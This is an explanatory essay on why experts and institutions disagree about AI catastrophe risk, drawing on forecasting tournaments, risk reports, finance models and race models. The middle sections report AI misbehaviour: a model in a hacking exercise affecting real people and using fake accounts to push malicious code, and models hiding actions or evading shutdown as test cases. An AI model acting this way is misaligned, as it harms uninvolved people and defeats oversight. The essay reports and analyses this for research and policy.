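The evidence counted against Alexander's explanation. Participants could summarise the other side's case well, both during the project and in surveys afterwards, so ignorance of the arguments didn't explain why the sceptics stayed at a tenth of a percent. The groups had started with different views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which would make a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species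 often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future.

The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of catastrophe. They preferred questions that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would take such a demonstration more seriously than any theory, and the concerned participants would be somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned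 participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Other questions mattered mostly to one side. The concerned group wanted to know how research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help create lethal technologies or make harmful attempts to gain power. Economic effects and many milestones in AI ability, which take up much of the public debate, hardly changed anyone's views. A negotiator may therefore spend a year establishing facts that trouble her own side but don't matter to the other.

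Several sceptics didn't find their estimates comforting. One said that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Eight weeks of argument hadn't produced a shared probability, but these two might well have accepted some of the same precautions as the concerned group.

### Scoring the early forecasts

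By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where an AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%, and the specialists 8.6%. Across all four outcomes, the superforecasters' average was 9.7% and the specialists' was 24.6%.

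Each of the four results was thus two to four times as likely by the specialists' forecasts as by the superforecasters'. All four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and multiplying the ratios together would overstate the case for trusting the worried side. The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The median specialist expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, while the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot to happen in their own fields, which helped their forecasts on AI but hurt them on climate technology.

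Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The Institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was related to their views about the long run, and the correlations were all close to zero. A government therefore can't settle the argument about catastrophe by comparing the groups' forecasting records so far.

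Faster AI progress also leaves much of the dispute unresolved. In the 2023 collaboration, both sides already put the probability of very powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, and the sceptics' low estimate of the risk depended on what they expected to happen afterwards. Still, a sceptic who expected humans to stay in charge until 2450 should worry if progress is faster than they predicted.

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists at 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has also started a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who give new forecasts roughly every month. Repeated forecasts from the same people could show which events change whose views, which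 a single survey can't.

### Causes, predictions and values

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried a much lighter intervention. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded, two thirds of them academics. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a five-point scale. Each then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

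Respondents became very slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a very large change in views. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read.

Field's more useful finding is that respondents' answers clustered around two views. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and they thought talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw it as an agent that may become uncontrollable and develop a drive to preserve itself. The tool view was more common among respondents who didn't know AI safety terms. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors,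 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, teaching people about the research would reduce part of the disagreement. But existing worry about AI could just as easily lead people to read about the risks. The link is also weak. Familiarity with one central concept, instrumental convergence (the idea that systems with very different goals will all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown), accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people called the risks overstated. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration remained sceptical after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject.

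Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026; first version December 2025), in *Why They Disagree*, asked what kind of claim people disagree about. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series popular with AI researchers, and used language models to break each guest's remarks about AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value, and filled in premises that a speaker had left unstated. The researchers then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

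On existential risk, 40.1% of the roots of disagreement were causal, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were present facts and 11.1% were values. Facts accounted for nearly 39% of what the guests said on the subject, so they disagreed about facts relatively rarely given how often they discussed them. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from one system's failure.

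This fits the adversarial collaboration and suggests that a joint statement of the facts would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. But the study covers only what guests chose to say on podcasts, and it gave them no chance to change their minds. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. Their review tested whether the models extracted the guests' arguments accurately more than whether they sorted the disagreements correctly.

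The low figure for values also needs care when applied to governments. Two people can both call extinction unacceptable and still differ over how much growth or military advantage they would give up to make it slightly less likely. In the notation used earlier, they agree that D is large but not on how large it is compared with V. Negotiators will face this disagreement early, though interviewers who ask whether AI will kill everyone may never reach it.

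### One risk report and two organisations

Organisations in a dispute, unlike volunteers, have a reputation and often a business to protect. In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the dangers from its own models. It raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating covers roughly the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions.

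Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm unnoticed. Another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the company's tests. A third is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

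METR read the internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

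Agreement of this kind may not last. Suppose, hypothetically, that the risk is the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that safeguards fail. A lab puts these at 20%, 5% and 50%, and an evaluator puts them at 2%, 50% and 50%, so both estimate the risk at 0.5%. A year later the models are stronger, and both raise the first number to 80%. The lab's estimate is now 2% and the evaluator's is 20%. A regulator who had recorded only the totals would think the disagreement was new, though the two had disagreed all along about whether a model would try to cause a catastrophe.

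METR and Anthropic had seen much of the same evidence, but not all of it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, while Anthropic also had access to its models, logs and staff. Anthropic withheld some examples from the published version, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with the same priors as METR who read only the public report could therefore have been more reassured than METR was. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions before publication.

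Giving METR more access to data didn't remove its differences with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its claim of "very low" risk from models automating research and development. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on that subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Whether a company has crossed a threshold matters more to a regulator than whether the risk is called "low" or "very low", because crossing it is supposed to trigger action.

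Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks most company claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view instead of trusting the investigators' judgement. Competing labs would also learn about each other's practices, which they can't easily discuss in private.

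The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or awareness of being tested.

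The two sides disagree about how to read the evidence, so repeating the same exercise wouldn't help them agree, though an exercise that the models couldn't distinguish from ordinary work might help.

### Why small movement doesn't prove different priors

If the people in the 2023 collaboration had shared a prior, trusted each other and updated by Bayes' rule, they should have ended much closer together. At least one of those conditions failed, but we can't tell which from the study.

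Weak incentives may be one reason the disagreement persists. The organisers of a tournament can reward a good forecast for 2025, but a prize paid in 2101 will not make anyone think harder about extinction today. Participants lose nothing by answering 25% or 0.1%, and they may lose standing among colleagues if they change their answer. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this probably reflects trust, since respected peers who change their minds have presumably learned something, but they say conformity may also play a part.

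Selection also matters because the researchers chose people for their strong disagreement, and such people are more likely to be stubborn than a random group. Selection could also create a little false convergence, since people picked for extreme answers will often give milder ones the next time. AI is not obviously a special case, either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars from other adversarial collaborations reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

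A single percentage may also make people look more certain than they are. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. A ministry that says 5% and a lab that says 1% may each be picking a point from a wide range, and the two ranges could overlap almost completely.

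Still, the evidence leans towards differing priors, in the practical sense that the gap remains after the two sides share their information. The sceptics and the concerned participants understood each other, agreed about much of the near future, and didn't expect the next few years to settle the matter. The sceptics started from the assumption that change is slow, and the concerned participants from the fate of the large mammals. Those starting points are about as close as a study is likely to get to observing a prior.

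The sceptics of 2023 also said that real demonstrations would change their views, and some have now occurred in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community has largely interpreted the year's break-ins as an alignment crisis. They present their own view as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. Asking the original 22 people the same questions again would show whether the sceptics' views changed as much as they predicted.

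The studies establish very little about governments. None of them measured a ministry's or negotiating team's probability estimate, and it isn't clear that such a body has one. An official's private estimate could differ from her department's published position, and both could differ from the estimate that would explain what the department does. Security services may also hold evidence that no volunteer has seen. The British comparison concerned one model's behaviour, which is very different from the US and Chinese governments exchanging estimates of extinction risk.

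### Asking for conditional forecasts

A negotiator can use the collaboration's method with other participants. She first asks each party separately which observations in the next year or two would most change its estimate, because the two sides' answers tend to differ. For every observation on either list, each party then gives three numbers: the chance that it occurs, the probability of catastrophe if it occurs, and the probability of catastrophe if it doesn't.

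A party's estimates of the risk after a bad result and after a good one, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is, must average to its present estimate. If a ministry now at 20% says it would move to 26% after a bad result and 25% after a good one, it has contradicted itself, because both figures are above 20%. Its staff should resolve the contradiction among themselves before they talk to other parties.

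Here are invented answers from a worried party at 20% and a confident party at 1%.

| Observation | Due within | Chance of "yes": worried / confident | Worried party's p if yes / no | Confident party's p if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model sets a record on a mathematics test | 2 months | 90% / 90% | 20% / 20% | 1% / 1% |
| A lab finds that a model hid its actions in ordinary use | 6 months | 30% / 10% | 27% / 17% | 1.9% / 0.9% |
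| An outside evaluator finds that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 18 months | 60% / 10% | 26% / 11% | 5.5% / 0.5% |

The mathematics record comes first but is useless here, because the answer won't change either party's view. The lab's finding at six months is the earliest observation on which their predictions differ. It won't bring their views together, but it will be a first small test of whose picture of the technology predicts better, because the worried party thinks a "yes" is three times as likely as the confident party does.

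The evaluator's finding at 18 months is worth waiting for. The gap between the parties is now 19 points, and it would widen to 20.5 after a "yes" or narrow to 10.5 after a "no". The worried party's probabilities imply an average gap of 16.5 points, and the confident party's imply 11.5. Both expect the gap to shrink because each expects the evidence to move the other towards its own view. They can both expect this only because they disagree about the chance of a "yes". If both had put that chance at 30%, with conditional forecasts to match, neither could have expected the gap to narrow on average. Questions on which everyone predicts the same answer are easy to agree on for a joint work programme, but they are unsuitable for narrowing disagreement.

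The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains the participants' conditional forecasts and the code for analysing them, which a negotiator's staff could adapt. Parties to a real negotiation have more reason to answer dishonestly than volunteers do. A lab that dislikes inspections can say that no finding would change its mind, and a government can name a finding that it knows will never come. If the parties had to bet on their answers, they would stand to lose money by answering this way. An agreement can also base obligations on what is observed, whatever either side later says it believes.

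Even without those devices, the negotiator should keep the sheet. Suppose the evaluator finds that a model can copy itself, and the confident party, which had said this would raise its estimate to 5.5%, says its estimate is still 1%. She can ask what was wrong with the finding, and whether the party would have raised the same objection if the evaluator had found that the model couldn't copy itself.

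## How the most confident investors and developers set the pace

People who remain confident about AI after hearing the evidence can fund or build it, and those who remain worried can't stop them just by refusing to take part. The pace of development may therefore depend more on the most confident people than on average opinion. Economists studied a similar problem in stock markets decades ago, and their models help show when optimists prevail and what can restrain them.

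### Prices that only the optimists set

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that share prices lean towards the optimists' views when pessimists can't short shares, or bet that their price will fall. An investor usually shorts a share by borrowing it, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less. If she thinks a share is overpriced but can't short it, she can only stay out of the market.

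Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, work out the price in a simple version of Miller's argument. Investors' estimates of the share's value range evenly from μ − κ to μ + κ, so μ is the average opinion and κ measures how much they disagree. They also want compensation for risk, which would lower the price by an amount c if they all agreed. With short positions, the price is μ − c. Without them, and with κ at least as large as c, the price is

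μ + κ − 2√(κc).

Suppose the average estimate is $100 and c is $4. If investors can sell short, the price is $96, however much they disagree. If they can't, and estimates run from $75 to $125, the price is $105, and only the 40% of investors with estimates above $105 own the share. If estimates run from $64 to $136, the price rises to $112, although the average estimate is still $100.

An investor who values the share at $90 already owns none, so the price doesn't change if she lowers her estimate to $50.

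Evidence from real markets is mixed. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* reports significant overpricing of shares when investors disagreed and short selling was difficult, but no systematic overpricing when only one of these conditions held. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* reports higher returns on shares about which analysts disagreed more, the opposite of what Miller's argument implies.

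### Buying in order to resell

Investors can also sell to each other later. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed that this option to resell can push a share's price above what even the most optimistic investor would pay to keep it forever.

In their example, a share pays a dividend of $1 or nothing each year, and a dollar due next year is worth 75 cents today. Two groups of traders have plenty of money but can't sell short. Ana is a typical member of one group, and Ben is a typical member of the other. Ana thinks a dividend is more likely after a year without one, while Ben thinks dividends come in runs.

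| | After a year without a dividend | After a year with a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dividend next year, according to Ana | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Chance of a dividend next year, according to Ben | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Value to Ana if she had to keep the share | $1.33 | $1.22 |
| Value to Ben if he had to keep the share | $1.45 | $1.91 |
| Market price | $1.85 | $2.08 |
| Owner | Ana | Ben |

Ben would pay more than Ana to keep the share in either kind of year, so one might expect him always to own it, at a price of $1.45 or $1.91. But then Ana could buy at $1.45 after a year without a dividend, wait for the next dividend, and sell to Ben at $1.91. By her probabilities this plan is worth $1.75, so she bids the price up. Ben now knows that he can sell to Ana for $1.75 when a run of dividends ends, which makes the share worth $2.03 to him while the run lasts. Each increase justifies another, smaller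 one, until the prices settle at $1.85 and $2.08. After a year without a dividend, the share is then worth

0.75 × [½ × 1.85 + ½ × (1 + 2.08)] = 1.85

to Ana, which is what she pays. That is about 50 cents more than the share would be worth to her if she had to keep it, and she pays the extra because she expects Ben to overpay.

An investor in AI could reason in the same way. She may doubt that a lab will ever earn back what it spends, but buy its shares before a new model comes out because she expects the model to impress other people. A high valuation therefore doesn't prove that anyone expects the lab to earn enough to justify it.

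Ana and Ben never learn, because each is certain their own probabilities are right. *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2002; final version 2003) gave a more realistic reason for lasting disagreement. Two groups see the same two sources of news about a company, and each overestimates the accuracy of a different source. Suppose the sources are equally accurate, but each group thinks its favourite's errors are half their actual size. If it weights the sources in the standard way, by the inverse square of their errors, it gives its favourite four times the weight of the other. When one source points to a value of $10 and the other to $5, one group estimates $9 and the other $6. If the sources later swap values, the estimates swap too, and the group that now has the higher estimate buys the share from the other.

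Both groups know exactly how far apart their estimates are, yet the estimates don't converge. Even small disagreements can produce a large gap between a share's price and what it is worth to an owner who keeps it, because the owner has many chances to resell. In one calibrated example, a tax of slightly over 1% on trades shrinks the gap by only about 10%. More informative news can widen the gap if the groups disagree about how reliable that news is. This could happen with AI shares when a lab publishes test results that investors interpret differently.

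Scheinkman and Xiong describe a model in which moderately over-optimistic investors may survive in the market over the long run, because they take bigger risks and can earn higher returns.

### Borrowed money

Borrowing gives optimists more influence. The economist John Geanakoplos calls the people who value an asset most its "natural buyers". In lecture slides, Geanakoplos (2010) explains that borrowing lets a small group of them buy a huge amount of assets. If lenders require 20% of the price up front, optimists can buy all the shares with only 20% of the money needed to buy them outright.

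Optimists who borrow 80% of an asset's price lose 5% of their own capital when the price falls 1%. According to Marginal Revolution's *The rising fortunes of John Geanakoplos* (2009), bad news can make lenders demand more money up front, which forces the optimists to sell. Prices fall, lenders become more cautious, and the optimists have to sell again.

AI companies are borrowing heavily. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin, an economist, mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest of its kind in history. Selling bonds to build data centres differs from buying shares with borrowed money, but it may also increase the influence of confident people, because lenders only have to believe that the company will repay them and needn't share its views about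 the technology or its safety. If lenders became nervous about profits, construction could slow sharply even if nobody had changed their mind about the risk of catastrophe.

### From investors to developers

None of these economists was writing about AI development, so applying their models to it is an analogy. People who think the danger is low fund and do the work. Those who think it is high can decline to invest or to work for a lab, but they have no equivalent of a short position that slows the work down. They can short the stock of a listed AI company, but the company may keep building anyway, and no one could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

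The analogy does not extend to who bears the loss from a mistake. Investors who are too optimistic about a share lose mostly their own money and their lenders', whereas everyone suffers the loss D if confident developers are wrong about catastrophe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations like this, in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone.

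Suppose five developers put the probability of catastrophe at 1, 3, 5, 10 and 30%. They all care about the common good, and all think a catastrophe would be 24 times as bad as success would be good. Building then looks worthwhile only to a developer whose estimate is under 4%, so the developers at 1% and 3% build. A developer who held the average estimate, 9.8%, or the median, 5%, would not. If the most worried developer raised its estimate from 30% to 90%, the same two would still build.

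Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each party's estimate of an initiative's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each party then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the initiative is good. If e is that chance and N is the number of parties, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

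1 − (1 − e)ᴺ,

which is about 50% with four parties and 97% with twenty. Nobody has to be selfish or biased towards action. It's enough that the most favourable estimate decides.

The same problem arises in reverse when any one party can block a joint action, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. The most confident developer can likewise block a slowdown that works only if every leading developer joins.

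The model assumes that the parties' errors are independent and centred on the truth. If that held for the five developers, their average estimate of 9.8% would probably be better than 1%. But if they differ because of their priors, there is no particular reason to think the average is more accurate. The same two developers still build, but whether that is too many depends on whose prior is closer to the truth.

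### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which parties in this position should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They suggest several ways to do this.

The parties can share their data and reasoning, but that may take too long, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing, as the forecasters in the 2023 collaboration did.

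A party can instead lower its own estimate to allow for the chance that it is the most optimistic of the group. Careful bidders at auctions do the same, bidding below their first estimate because winning would mean that everyone else thought the item was worth less. Suppose the true values of possible initiatives and the errors in the parties' estimates both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two parties, each should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. This calculation assumes that the parties have identical priors, though, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do it in practice.

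The remaining approach lets parties keep their beliefs but asks them to defer to the group when they act. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, because height is unrelated to optimism. A majority vote is better, as it uses everyone's judgement and limits the influence of extreme estimates. In the example, the developers would vote three to two against building. If they couldn't hold a vote, each could imagine one and follow the result. The developer with the 3% estimate would hold back if it knew the others' estimates, but might go ahead if it assumed they thought much as it did.

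Scientists have deferred to a group decision in this way before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar agreed on guidelines for the work.

Deferring to the law works less well between countries, because the work can go ahead wherever the government judges it most favourably. Voting also requires deciding who can take part. If only those able to build AI can vote, a company that stayed out because it feared the technology has no say, and the voters will tend to be the more confident ones. The people whom a catastrophe would kill may have a better claim to vote than either the builders or the companies that stayed out. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that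 a country determined to go ahead whatever the result should perhaps lose its vote.

### Objections to the curse

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse in its full form applies only to naive parties. A rational party notices that its choice matters only if everyone else holds back, which would suggest that they saw something bad. But if everyone always held back, their inaction would reveal nothing, so in the post's solution each party with a favourable impression goes ahead only some of the time.

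One case in the post has 15 parties whose private impressions are right 75% of the time, with good and bad initiatives equally likely. Each party with a favourable impression should go ahead about 15% of the time. If they all do this and the initiative is harmful, the post's formulas imply a chance of about 43% that at least one goes ahead, compared with 99% if they all follow their impressions. A majority vote would approve a harmful initiative less than 2% of the time.

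So being rational helps, but less than voting does. According to the post, the parties don't need identical priors for the main result, but they do have to treat each other's restraint as evidence. The developer at 1% may believe that the others hold back only because they started from an unreasonable prior, in which case it learns almost nothing from their restraint.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support the principle of conformity, a worry Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them.

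To the objection that mavericks have often done good by defying their peers, Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, saying that they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues add that defiance may have been useful mainly because earlier societies were too deferential. History is also a poor guide to the worst outcomes, since nobody would be around to record an action that killed everyone. The objection seems strong for most inventions, but it is weaker where one mistake could be final.

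### Brakes on the optimists

Worried people have more influence than the stock-market analogy suggests when they can stop someone else from building. A regulator can refuse a permit, a board can dismiss an executive, staff can leave, and customers can buy elsewhere. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) reports that AI shares fell in early November 2026 as investors worried about tighter regulation and permits for data centres. The prospect of new rules thus affected AI companies' value, although the reasons for such rules may be unrelated to catastrophe.

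A regulator's power changes whose risk estimate determines whether developers build. In the example, a regulator with authority over all five developers would stop the two that want to build if it estimated the risk at 5%, but would let them go ahead if it estimated the risk at 2%. A regulator with an estimate of 30% could not stop them if its authority covered only the three developers that were already holding back.

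Staff have a less certain influence on the pace. A lab may slow down if it can't replace the people who leave. But if those worried about risk leave, the remaining staff will be more confident on average, and fewer people inside the lab will object.

Some developers aren't confident. Amodei runs a leading lab despite his warnings about AI risk. A worried developer may build because it expects its rivals to build anyway, so its decision depends on what it expects them to do as well as on its own estimate of the risk.

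### What share prices and interest rates reveal

Investors have no use for money after human extinction, so a risk of extinction lowers the value of every asset that pays out later, not just AI companies' shares. Suppose a share would be worth $200 and a bond $100 if there were no risk of extinction before they paid out. A 10% chance of extinction lowers these values to $180 and $90, and the share still costs twice as much as the bond. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) prove in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that for any two assets that pay out at the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect if money still has value.

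Interest rates may be more informative. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise sharply if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to pay more. A common version of the theory gives

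real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + 2 × growth rate,

where impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and the 2 is a typical assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value to them. With impatience at 1% and growth in spending per person at 1%, the rate is 3%. Adding a 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 8%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, which would raise the rate far more.

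Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Because 30- to 50-year real rates were low when they first made their argument, they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Critics doubt several steps in the argument. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth isn't a single thing. People who fear extinction may also keep saving for the futures in which they survive. Commenters on *AGI and the EMH*, an online version of the argument, disagree about whether traders think about AI timelines or could profit from doing so.

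Miller's reasoning suggests another problem, though he wasn't writing about AI or government bonds. People who expect neither a boom nor extinction have the most reason to buy 30-year bonds, and their purchases could keep the rate low. Someone who expects a boom or extinction could borrow heavily and spend the money now, but few households can borrow large sums for 30 years at the government's rate.

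Andrews and Farboodi tested how American government bonds reacted to 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, the returns that buyers earn on the bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the standard theory, this would mean the average release lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters by about 0.1 percentage points.

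It would be odd if better AI made investors expect less growth, and yields could fall for other reasons. AI may shift income towards rich people, who save more of it, which pushes yields down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers a different explanation, and Andrews and Farboodi describe related work by Howard Kung and colleagues in which good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. Their data can't settle which explanation is right, but the results do suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI.

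Real interest rates rose in 2026. In March, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He thought markets still weren't expecting anything like 30% growth soon. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that by August, real borrowing costs across major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. In September, *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in American 10-year yields since late February was in real rates rather than expected inflation.

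These increases don't show that investors had come to expect a boom or a catastrophe, because companies that borrow to build data centres can push rates up whatever anyone believes about extinction. Brooks blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November. However, MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields dropped sharply during another fall in AI shares in October, as nervous investors bought government bonds for safety. By 12 November, yields were rising again because investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

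Even a perfectly working bond market might not show whether the worried party or the confident party was setting prices. The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration ended with a median estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.3% a year, which by the formula would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the real rate. The sceptics' 0.12% would add almost nothing. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by 3 to 4 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and inflation. A difference of 0.3 points would be very hard to detect within a rise that large.

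## Working out what different beliefs do to a race

Economists and political scientists model the pressure on worried developers to keep up with rivals as a race. Moving faster raises a competitor's chance of winning but lowers safety. In most of these models, every competitor has the same estimate of the risk. Different estimates can change who races and why.

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. Only one team succeeds, and its precautions determine the chance of disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams and their hostility to each other, and it can also grow when they know more about each other's progress. In this model, no disaster is worse than losing to a complete enemy, although an AI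 catastrophe could be far worse. Later models drop this limit, but their results differ on whether the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe would make the competitors stop.

### Why the size of the catastrophe can drop out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes two countries that could each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Deploying costs the leader I. If the AGI is safe, the leader gains V and the follower gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose D. With p as the probability of catastrophe, their expected payoffs are

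leader: (1 − p)V − pD − I

follower: −pD.

The follower stands to lose as much as the leader because holding back doesn't protect a country from the other's AGI. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's shows how much better it is to lead. The two pD terms cancel and leave

(1 − p)V − I,

which doesn't contain D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose V is 100, D is 1,000, I is 5 and p is 10%. Leading is worth 90 − 100 − 5 = −15, and following is worth −100. A country that is sure the other will deploy therefore tries to deploy first, even though it expects a loss and would have had 0 if neither had deployed. If D is 2,000, leading is worth −115 and following −200, so leading is still better by the same 85.

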